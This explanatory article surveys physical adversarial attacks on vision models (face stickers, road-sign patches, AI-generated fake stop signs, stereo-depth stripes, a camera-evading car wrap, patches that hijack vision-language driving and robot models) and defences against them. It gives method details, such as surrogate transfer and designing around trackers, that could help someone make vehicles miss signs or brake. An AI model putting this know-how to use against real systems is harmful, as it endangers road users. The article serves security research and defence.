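| FaceNet | 76.3% | 478 | 79.5% | 11,640 |
| SphereFace | 64.1% | 629 | 67.3% | 13,128 |
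| CosFace | 69.8% | 484 | 73.9% | 12,804 |

The guided search finds a working placement for nearly every face that has one, using a few hundred queries. But an attack with only two parameters is limited. On a fifth to a third of the faces, the exhaustive search found no placement of that sticker that worked. A method that can change the sticker's colours has many more options.

The attacker also has little control over the result. Impersonation succeeded for about 30% to 51% of faces, depending on the model, sticker and photo collection, and the target was always the person the model already ranked second. Impersonating a person chosen in advance, as the eyeglass wearers tried to do, is much harder.

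In the physical test, people wore the stickers in the computed positions and turned their heads in front of a camera. Wei and colleagues published results for only nine of the participants, so these figures may overstate how well the method works. The models misidentified those nine people in 82% to 98% of video frames. When the calculation ignored how a sticker bends around a cheek, the rate fell to between 33% and 60%.

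The same search also worked on a version of YOLO trained to detect Chinese road signs. In tests on digital images, a well-placed sticker made the detector misread or miss the sign in 83.5% of cases, after an average of 435 queries. Some of these failures may be due to obstruction, since a sticker hides part of a sign wherever it is placed. The researchers also put stickers on real signs and photographed them from 1 and 3 metres away. In their examples, the detector read a speed limit of 100 as 40 or 30.

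Wei and colleagues considered gradient estimation unrealistic for patterns as large as printed hats or glasses because it would take too many queries. The results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest that it is possible but takes many queries, at least when the model returns full scores. Kaznacheev and colleagues used ArcFace's similarity scores to design a forehead patch, which shows that a printed pattern can work without gradients.

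### Borrowing gradients from another model

Instead of querying the target, an attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model. The computational argument therefore supports only the claim that designing a detailed pattern pixel by pixel is much easier with gradients from some model, which need not be the one under attack. Whether the attacker needs the target's own gradients depends on how well the pattern transfers from the surrogate to the target, and only experiments can show that.

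The earliest physical evidence of transfer came from Kurakin and colleagues, who printed a photograph of a washing machine and two perturbed versions of it, then pointed a phone running TensorFlow's camera demo app at the prints. The app recognised the clean picture but misclassified the perturbed ones. The researchers suggested that their results would extend trivially to attackers without access to the model, but they did not run detailed experiments on transfer. Because the demonstration used only one photograph, it shows that transfer is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens.

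Brown and colleagues tested transfer more systematically, though only with image files. They computed a toaster patch on four of their five ImageNet classifiers, then tested it on the fifth, whose gradients they had not used, by inserting it into 400 pictures. The patch also fooled the fifth classifier, but it had to be fairly large to do so reliably. Using several surrogate models presumably helped, because a pattern that exploits a peculiarity of one model does little to fool the other three.

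The researchers also tried a printed patch on Demitasse, a phone app from another developer. The patch sometimes worked, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, so the weak result could be due to the printer as well as the unfamiliar model.

The best early measurements come from the stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues designed using YOLO v2. The researchers ran their videos of the signs through Faster R-CNN, whose gradients they had not used, and counted the frames in which it failed to detect a stop sign.

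| Setting and attack | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, poster | 85.6% | 85.9% (189 of 220 frames) |
| Indoors, stickers | 85.0% | 58.9% (146 of 248 frames) |
| Outdoors, poster | 72.5% | 40.2% (84 of 209 frames) |
| Outdoors, stickers | 63.5% | 18.9% (47 of 249 frames) |

Indoors, the poster worked as well on Faster R-CNN as on YOLO v2. Outdoors, both attacks lost much more of their effect on Faster R-CNN. A pattern that barely fools a model it wasn't designed for may fail when the light or distance changes. A car that used Faster R-CNN and relied on the result from most frames would still have recognised both signs outdoors.

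Even these transfer rates may overstate how well the attacks transfer. As with YOLO v2, the researchers gave no figures for an unaltered sign, and their version of Faster R-CNN accepted only detections with at least 80% confidence, a strict threshold that makes a detector more likely to miss ordinary signs too. In the ShapeShifter drive-by tests, a different version of Faster R-CNN detected the real stop sign in every frame, which suggests that ordinary misses were rare, at least in that setting. But the stickers' rate outdoors was only 18.9%, so a modest number of such misses could account for much of it.

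Face patterns have transferred less well. Wei and colleagues tested adversarial hats and glasses on models whose gradients the attacks had not used, and the attacks succeeded for only 10% to 29% of faces. The researchers compared these success rates with those of their own stickers, but the comparison is uneven because the sticker search could query the target model hundreds of times.

### Patches around the edge of a road sign

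Recent work on road signs shows the promise and limits of surrogate models. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) put a narrow patterned ring around the edge of a sign, because drivers look mainly at the numbers or arrows in the middle. The ring's width was 4% of the picture's shorter side, and the ring covered less than 10% of the picture on average.

The attack assumes white-box access to the model used in the design. A segmentation model finds the sign's outline, and a second network then fills the ring with a pattern. The second network is trained to lower the classifier's score for the correct label, averaged over four randomly rotated, resized and relit copies of the picture. Other terms in the loss keep the ring's colour and texture close to the sign's.

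Ji and colleagues trained four classifiers on the same collection of Chinese road signs. In image files, the patches succeeded in 80% to 92% of cases against the classifier that had supplied the gradients. For the physical test, they printed signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the photographs. All four classifiers identified the clean printouts correctly.

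| Classifier | Role in the attack | Misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN | Supplied the gradients | 78.3% |
| ResNet50 | Transfer | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | Transfer | 46.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | Transfer | 43.3% |

The patches kept more than half their success rate on the other models. However, the experiment favoured transfer in three ways. The attack was untargeted, all the models had been trained on the same pictures, and the researchers chose patches made on GTSRB-CNN because these had transferred best in the digital tests. Patches made on the other three classifiers had only limited success against GTSRB-CNN. An attacker who cannot test the target therefore cannot know in advance whether patches made on a chosen surrogate will transfer well.

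### Signs made with a text-to-image model

The surrogate matters less if the attacker restricts the design to patterns that many models interpret in the same way. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to design posters that a detector mistakes for road signs. One prompt describes a stop sign with a ghost painted on it instead of the word "STOP". The attack, DiffSign, is meant to cause a false detection, unlike the earlier stop-sign attacks, which were meant to prevent a correct one.

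It assumes white-box access to the detector YOLO v5 during the design. Stable Diffusion starts with random noise $X_T$ and removes it step by step until it reaches a finished picture $X_0$. DiffSign inserts the picture into a street scene and computes the detection loss

$$L_d = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\big(0,\; \tau - c_i\big)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the detector's score for the chosen sign in one of the $k$ boxes that best match the poster's position, and $\tau$ is the score needed for a detection. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a box that scores 0.2 adds 0.09 to the sum, while a box that already scores 0.5 adds nothing. A second loss keeps the picture close to the unusual part of the prompt, such as the ghost.

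YOLO v5 supplies the gradient at the finished picture. Carrying it back through every step of the image generator would take a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues approximate it:

$$\nabla_{X_T} L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_T}}\, \nabla_{X_0} L$$

Here $L$ combines the two losses, and $\alpha_T$ is a known constant from the generator's noise schedule. The formula treats the whole generating process as if it had only rescaled the picture. This resembles the straight-through estimator that Xu and colleagues used for a real printer. DiffSign then adjusts the starting noise and one of the generator's text inputs, and creates a new picture.

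This method needs gradients even though an image generator draws the pattern. In simulation, removing the detection loss cut the success rate from above 80% to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed limit signs. An earlier method that relied on prompts without gradient guidance averaged 15.3% across eight detectors when its pictures did not contain the word "STOP".

The gradients could also come from a model other than the target. Ma and colleagues printed the stop-sign poster at 60 by 60 centimetres and filmed it head-on in sunlight from up to 30 metres away.

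| Detector | Frames with a false stop sign |
|---|---|
| YOLO v5 (supplied the gradients) | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% |
| DETR | 99% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98% |
| YOLO v3 | 94% |
| YOLO v11 | 81% |
| YOLO v4 | 64% |

Four of the other detectors were fooled at least as often as the one used in the design. For YOLO v4, the success rate fell from 100% within 10 metres to 17% beyond 25 metres. The results also depended on the test. In simulated scenes, DETR reported a stop sign in only 42% of cases.

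This transfer is unusual. In the same simulations, an older attack that changed individual pixels using gradients from YOLO v3 fooled that detector 98.6% of the time, but it fooled the other seven only 0.5% to 20.4% of the time.

Ma and colleagues say the reason for the strong transfer remains poorly understood. One likely explanation is that the posters keep features of real signs that every detector has learned. When the researchers removed one feature at a time from the prompt, the attack succeeded 82% of the time without the word "STOP" but 62% without the octagonal shape, while people relied mainly on the word. The posters may therefore exploit what detectors have in common more than any one model's peculiarities. The disguise was not perfect, since 21% of the 121 people surveyed thought the DiffSign picture contained a real stop sign. The next section covers the researchers' tests on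 two production cars.

### Stripes that mislead a pair of cameras

Some patterns work because of a known weakness in the task, so the attacker may not need gradients. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes such an attack on stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras.

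A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one. For each point $x$ in the left picture, the software looks for the shift $d$ that gives the best match in the right picture, and converts it to a distance $Z$:

$$d^*(x) = \underset{d}{\arg\min}\; C(x, d), \qquad Z = \frac{fB}{d^*}$$

where $C$ measures the mismatch, $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. If a pattern repeats every $s$ pixels, then

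$$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$$

for any whole number $n$, so several shifts match about equally well. For example, take a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart. An object 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels. If its stripes repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels also fit, and these correspond to distances of 15 and 7.5 metres.

In one test, the Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger braking. The University of Florida does not specify what access the attacker needs. But the team found the same weakness across multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and an ordinary striped fence can cause similar errors. The attack therefore depends much less on one model's weights than a computed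 sticker does.

Repeating a pattern does not always fool a depth model, though. *DepthVanish* reports that a model estimated the distance to a small patch with a repeated pattern as 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7 metres. But the Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The placement and details of the pattern probably explain some of the difference. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a search over general types of pattern instead of individual pixels. The most effective patches combined repeated blocks with dense gaps and sharp edges, and the researchers tested them with cameras on a ground vehicle that drove up to the patches.

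In these attacks, the attacker uses an understanding of how the system works instead of gradients. The attacks are less flexible than those that use gradients. Stripes can change an estimated distance, but this method would not make a classifier label a turtle as a rifle.

### Copying the target

An attacker who can query the target but wants exact gradients can try model extraction, which means submitting many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy that produces similar outputs. Eykholt and colleagues gave extraction as one of their reasons for assuming white-box access in the road-sign experiments, arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle's systems and closely approximate its model.

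Gradient estimation needs new queries to the target model at every step, while extraction needs them only to train the copy. The attacker can then use the copy to compute as many gradients over as many views as needed, without querying the target again.

Eykholt and colleagues cited earlier research on model extraction but did not try it on a vehicle. Their argument is a reason to take white-box attacks seriously, but it doesn't show that stealing a model from a car is practical. A copy can also give the same answers as the original on ordinary pictures and still have different gradients, so it remains a surrogate, and the attacker still has to find out whether patterns made on it transfer to the original. Recovering the actual weights from the car's computer would remove this uncertainty, but that is probably harder than imitating the model's answers.

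Researchers have used a learned copy in at least one physical attack. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for comparing such attacks, the vehicle camouflage CAMOU's designers trained a clone of the detector Mask R-CNN, which they treated as a black box. Two later camouflages, FCA and RAUCA, were designed using white-box access to YOLOv3 instead. *ALLUDE* lists RAUCA as the strongest published method before its own, which also optimises directly against its target, the detector DETR.

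### What public weights change

The weights of many models are free to download, so an attacker does not have to estimate gradients or train a copy. Athalye and colleagues attacked the pretrained Inception v3 that came with Google's TensorFlow software. For their stop-sign posters, Ma and colleagues downloaded YOLO v5 from its official website. The public version could not recognise Chinese speed limit signs, so they trained another copy on a public collection of road-sign photographs.

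If a product uses a public model unchanged, anyone who can identify the model has white-box access to it. If the manufacturer has trained a public model further on its own data, the original is an imperfect surrogate, but likely a better one than an unrelated model. If the manufacturer trains its own model from scratch, public models don't give an attacker its exact gradients, but the attacker can still design patterns on them and hope the patterns transfer.

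Public models also make it easy to discard weak patterns before printing anything. An attacker can optimise a pattern on four detectors, test it on a fifth and print it only if it fools that one too. Brown and colleagues used this setup to measure transfer, but it would work equally well as a filter. Filtering helps most if the target resembles the models in the test.

People can use an existing pattern without gradients, weights or queries. Brown and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could share a finished patch online for others to print, and they included a printable toaster sticker in their paper.

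## Tests on commercial vehicles and cameras, and defences

Most of the experiments described so far counted the images or video frames that a model got wrong. One wrong frame does not determine whether a car brakes, because several other parts of the system process the detector's output first, and an attack has to get past all of them.

The detector's output usually goes first to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. The tracker starts following a sign only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after several consecutive misses. Apollo, Baidu's driving software, sets these numbers to four and six. If a sticker hides a sign in 60% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, the chance that it hides the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. At a hiding rate of 98%, the chance is 89%.

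Some systems also remember signs after losing sight of them. A car whose map lists permanent stop signs can stop at one that its camera has missed. Radar and lidar can detect a pedestrian or vehicle that the camera has missed, but they are little help in reading a printed speed limit. Finally, a planner decides how the car should move, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking.

### Simulated cars and real stop signs

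In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best-known stop-sign attacks would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs using RP2 (the sticker method described earlier) and the later methods SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They filmed the signs at the roadside from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them in each distance range. They then simulated a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers, randomly dropping detections to match the measured rates.

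| Attack | Detector | Average share of frames missed | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The researchers ran each combination ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car never ran the sign.

The average for RP2 makes the attack look much stronger than it was. YOLO v2 did not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and five of the nine distance ranges in the average are farther away than that. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The stickers reduced detection only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter.

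Braking distance explains why. A car travelling at speed $v$ that slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, this is 15 metres. An attack that hides the sign only at closer range cannot prevent the car from stopping in time, because the car has already begun to brake. The attack has to work farther away, between the point where the detector would normally find the sign and the point where the car must start braking.

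Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around this range. They used EOT, as the earlier attacks had, but changed the sizes at which the program showed the sign to the detector. The earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally often, whereas a real car sees the sign at small sizes for much longer. A sign's size in pixels, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car moving at constant speed records frames in proportion to

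$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

As the sign grows from 40 to 41 pixels, for example, the camera takes about four times as many frames as when the sign grows from 80 to 81. The redesigned attack sampled sizes in these proportions and left out distances that could not affect whether the car stopped.

With both changes, the car ran the stop sign in about 70% of trials on average, compared with none before. The new size distribution alone gave 20%, and the restricted range alone gave 28%. The detector's average error rate rose much less. For FTE against YOLO v5, the share of missed frames rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the violation rate at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. The share of missed frames can therefore be a poor predictor of whether a car will stop.

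When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared, even the original FTE attack made it run the stop sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. At 35 mph, gentler braking increases the stopping distance from about 20 to 36 metres, so the detector has to detect the sign from farther away, where it looks much smaller.

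The researchers also tested the adversarial T-shirt in simulation against three versions of YOLO. The simulated vehicle hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original design and about 82% with a redesigned version. However, the comparison does not include a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so it does not establish how many of these collisions the pattern caused.

The simulator probably made it easier for the car to keep track of the sign than it would be on a real road, because it dropped detections independently in each frame. Neighbouring frames of a real video look alike, so a detector tends to miss a sign several times in a row, and longer runs of misses make a tracker more likely to drop the sign.

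### Three attacks on four production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early test on a real car, reported signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. The researchers did not need the system's weights. But they tested only one product, and the two later attacks on production vehicles were each tested on one model of car.

Ningfei Wang, who led the simulation study, also led a larger test of the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars, but all four are on a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

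They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and conversations with the original researchers. On the original surrogate models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE attacks worked about as well as the published versions, and the rebuilt SIB attack worked better.

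The researchers put the signs on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver would need it. Two of the cars displayed stop signs and three displayed speed limits, including one that displayed both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car, and the researchers tested each one three times.

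| Attack | Surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RP2 | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | **3 of 3** | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
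| FTE | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FTE | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. FTE, which had fooled an unidentified production car in its own paper, failed on all four cars. The cars recognised clean signs in every run. Wang and colleagues reported the two successful attacks to the manufacturer of Car 2.

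The two successes show that stickers designed on a public model can hide a stop sign from a commercially sold car. Three failed runs do not show that an attack never works, because one that works 30% of the time would still fail all three about a third of the time. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts every sale by all five candidate brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four.

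### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks did so much worse on cars than on research models. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. In every trial, three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker usually discards a hidden object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign and its position in memory until they had passed it.

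Such a memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single successful detection can undo the attack. It makes false signs easier for the same reason. If a car has $m$ separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds with probability $x$ each time, then

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of five attempts, the attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time, because all five attempts must succeed, but gets the car to accept a false one 97% of the time, because one success is enough. The success rate averaged over frames would be 50% in both cases.

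Success rates change with distance, so the researchers used a more general version for hiding attacks:

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $f_i$ is the success rate in the $i$-th of $n$ distance ranges, $d$ is the distance from which the car can detect a clean sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. The car travels $vt$ in that time, so it has $d/(vt)$ chances. The researchers applied this formula to printed stop signs they had filmed from up to 30 metres away, and averaged the results over several speeds and memorisation times.

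| Attack | White-box, average over frames | White-box, with sign memory | Transfer, average over frames | Transfer, with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

These figures probably underestimate how effective the attacks are. The formula multiplies the success rates as if each chance were independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The shortest memorisation time in the average is a single frame, which at 30 mph gives the car about 45 chances over 30 metres.

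Memory alone also cannot explain the results on the four cars. Car 1 was the only one that did not keep signs in memory, yet every attack on it failed. Both successful attacks were on Car 2, which did keep them in memory. The attacks' poor transfer to the cars' unknown models may matter at least as much.

The low test speed may also have made it easier for the cars to detect the sign, so some attacks that failed in the car park might succeed on a road. Driving 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than four seconds at 30 mph. If an attack had a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, independently of the other seconds, it would hide the sign for the whole approach about 9% of the time at 5 mph and 67% at 30 mph.

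The prediction about false signs has more support. In the same study, SIB's false stop signs had an estimated transfer rate of 64.2% once the calculation included memory, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. Ma and colleagues then tested their AI-generated false signs on production cars from two leading brands, again without access to the cars' software. The signs succeeded 97% of the time across several positions and two types of sign. In a separate driving simulation, they triggered an unnecessary emergency stop in every run, while earlier attacks never did. The car tests used a different attack and goal from the 30 combinations above, so the gap between 97% and 6.67% does not measure the effect of memory. It does show that some attacks on commercial cars succeed far more often than the hiding attacks did.

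### A patterned car and a Flock camera

In August 2026, a patterned car wrap received wide coverage as a way to defeat surveillance cameras. Flock Safety's roadside cameras read licence plates and also identify vehicles by features such as make, model and colour. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Swearingen said the test "proved it was effective", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). The camera still recorded the Yaris but reportedly did not classify it as a car.

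Swearingen's system generates patterns by trial and error, testing each one on detection software and adjusting it if the software still finds the object. Swearingen told reporters that about 31 million tests had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms in the trial, including some used in systems associated with Flock. This would make the Def Con test an example of transfer. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that Swearingen has published little technical detail, so outsiders cannot easily check the figures.

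Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. The video showed a more mixed result, according to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* (2026). The camera was more than 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle, and Swearingen said it saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%. With the pattern on the bodywork alone, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Neither article includes a response from Flock.

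This was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment. The people who made and promoted the wrap also ran the test and reported the result, and the coverage does not give the number of passes in each condition. The most useful missing comparison is a car with plain vinyl over its body and windows, because covering the windows removes a feature that a detector may rely on, whatever the pattern. The thermal-camera study described earlier included a similar control, with its insulating squares placed in random positions.

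The demonstration is some evidence that a commercial camera can miss a heavily altered car. It is much weaker evidence that the pattern caused the miss, and it gives no success rate that would apply to other cars or cameras.

### Models that steer vehicles and robots

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts these systems with older designs that have separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. A vision-language model can interpret the scene, choose an action and explain the choice. If a printed pattern changes the model's interpretation, the error may directly affect the driving decision unless the car has a separate tracker or other safeguard.

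Earlier attacks on such driving systems mostly altered the image file, according to *PhysPatch* (2025), which presents a printable alternative. The method chooses the patch's location, shape and content together, and places the patch only where someone could attach it in the street. The earlier universal toaster patch could lie anywhere in the picture, including places an attacker could not reach, such as the sky.

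The 3D-printed textures described earlier caused a real robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model to fail in about two-thirds of trials. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports a black-box test of a printed patch against a physical robot. The robot attempted three tasks, involving grasping, placing and manipulating objects, three times each. It failed every time with the patch in view, even when the researchers moved the patch.

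The patch worked in all nine trials, but one that worked only 72% of the time would produce the same result in about one of every 20 sets of nine trials. The researchers describe the physical trials as qualitative. They report a performance gap between simulated and physical attacks, which they attribute to several factors that make transfer harder.

An attack that only aims to make a robot fail is untargeted. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses an action and designs a natural-looking patch that should make the robot perform it. The study considers one attacker who has the model's gradients and another who can only submit pictures and instructions and observe the resulting actions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) separates the choice of action from the choice of object. An attacker may care less about how the arm moves than about which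 object it fails to pick up. The study also examines whether attacks transfer to world action models, which predict how a scene will change as part of deciding what to do.

All these studies concern models adapted for driving or robotics. They are only indirect evidence about general-purpose vision-language models, which are trained differently and do not normally control a vehicle or robot arm.

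### Training on attacked images

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the attacked images. It solves

$$\min_{F}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; J\big(F(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $F$ is the model, $x$ an image with correct label $y$, $\delta$ the perturbation and $J$ the loss. The inner part is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's: find the weights that keep this worst loss low. In practice, the program attacks each batch of training images using the model's current gradients, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. An attack of ten steps adds ten more forward and backward passes to each training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation.

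To train a model against patches, the program puts a small patch with unrestricted colours on each training image instead of faintly changing every pixel. A model trained against one kind of attack may remain vulnerable to another. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, write that the few defences against several kinds at once have had limited success. They knew of none that covered both faint perturbations and patches, the two attacks they studied. They also observe that recent progress on standard benchmarks had been slow and that defended models remained highly vulnerable.

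### Guarantees against small patches

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a stronger attack than the one used in training may still succeed. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation of a given kind can change the model's answer for a given image. For patches, one way to get such a proof is to limit how much any small area of the image can affect the model's decision.

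Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide. The defence cuts it into overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping around at the edge. A classifier looks at each of the 32 strips separately and casts one vote. A patch five pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so it can change at most eight votes. In general, for a patch of width $p$ and strips of width $s$, the answer is certain to stay the same if

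$$n_1 - n_2 > 2(p + s - 1)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the first and second labels. The factor of two is there because every changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up. If "stop" leads by 26 votes to 4, the worst possible patch reduces this to 18 against 12, and the answer is certified. If it leads by 22 to 8, the patch could reverse the result.

The proof holds for every possible pattern, even against an attacker with white-box access. But each vote relies on a narrow strip that may not contain enough of the sign to identify it, so the model makes more mistakes on ordinary images. The guarantee also covers only the stated size and number of patches. In this example, two five-pixel stickers at least three pixels apart could touch 16 strips, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough to certify the answer. A full-sign poster or a car wrap covers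 too much of the object for this kind of guarantee to apply.

A related method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the model's predictions for them. It can guarantee that faint perturbations spread over the whole image won't change the combined prediction. Covering a wider range of perturbations requires more noise, which makes the copies harder to classify.

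### Redesigning the signs

Road authorities decide what signs look like, which gives them an option that the developers of a face recognition system do not have. Shua and colleagues, among them Mahmood Sharif, the first author of the eyeglass attack, proposed changing the signs so that models can tell them apart more reliably under attack. They extended the formula for adversarial training with one more choice:

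$$\min_{S,\,F}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim I(S)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; J\big(F(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of sign designs, and $I(S)$ is the set of pictures that cameras would take of them. The method changed only the pictogram and its colour, and kept each sign's outer shape because triangles and circles have established meanings.

The program chose the pictograms one class at a time. For each candidate, it generated a set of pictures, adversarially trained a model on them, and measured the model's robust accuracy, the share of images it still classified correctly under attack. It kept the candidate with the highest score. The program used gradients to choose the colours, because colours can change gradually while pictograms are separate alternatives. It attacked the current signs, computed the gradient of the loss with respect to one pictogram's colour, and changed the colour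 to lower the loss. It kept training the model at the same time, because a model that had finished training would already be most robust on the old colours.

Combined with adversarial training, the new sign designs gave up to 25.18% higher robust accuracy than the best existing methods, and accuracy on unattacked images also rose. In a user study, people recognised the signs designed to resist one kind of attack as well as they recognised standard signs, but were slightly worse at recognising those designed to resist the other kind.

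The experiment was small, using seven pictograms and synthetic images that the researchers made by inserting the pictograms into photographs of Austrian highway signs. The models were classifiers, so the results do not show whether new designs would help a detector find a sign that someone is trying to hide. A country that adopted the proposal would also need to replace its signs, and cars would have to recognise both versions during the changeover.

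### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

A test of a defence needs new adversarial examples, computed with the defence included in the optimisation, because an attacker who knows about the defence can compute them too. Researchers defeated random resizing this way, using EOT. If old adversarial examples fail against the defended model, that shows only that patterns made for one model do not transfer to a slightly different one.

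The stop-sign simulations show the same problem with tracking and braking distance, which nobody had designed as defences. At the standard settings, they made every original attack fail, and a developer could have concluded that the car was safe. When Wang and colleagues designed the attack to account for them, the car ran the stop sign in most runs. No one has yet published a similar redesign for the sign memory seen in the production cars, so the low success rates on those cars apply to attackers who did not know about it.

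An attacker can also design an attack to avoid a defence without computing anything. Ma and colleagues note that false signs containing readable words such as "STOP" are vulnerable to ContraNet, a defence based on a picture's meaning, and they left such words out of their own signs. Shua and colleagues assumed an attacker with white-box access who would accept any wrong label, because an attacker with less knowledge or a narrower goal should do worse.

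Camera companies can also adapt to attacks by training their models on any pattern they have seen. Fast Company Middle East reports that Swearingen's project keeps its most effective patterns off the internet for this reason. But a camera still records a car that carries a pattern, so each drive past a working camera can give its operator a picture to train on.
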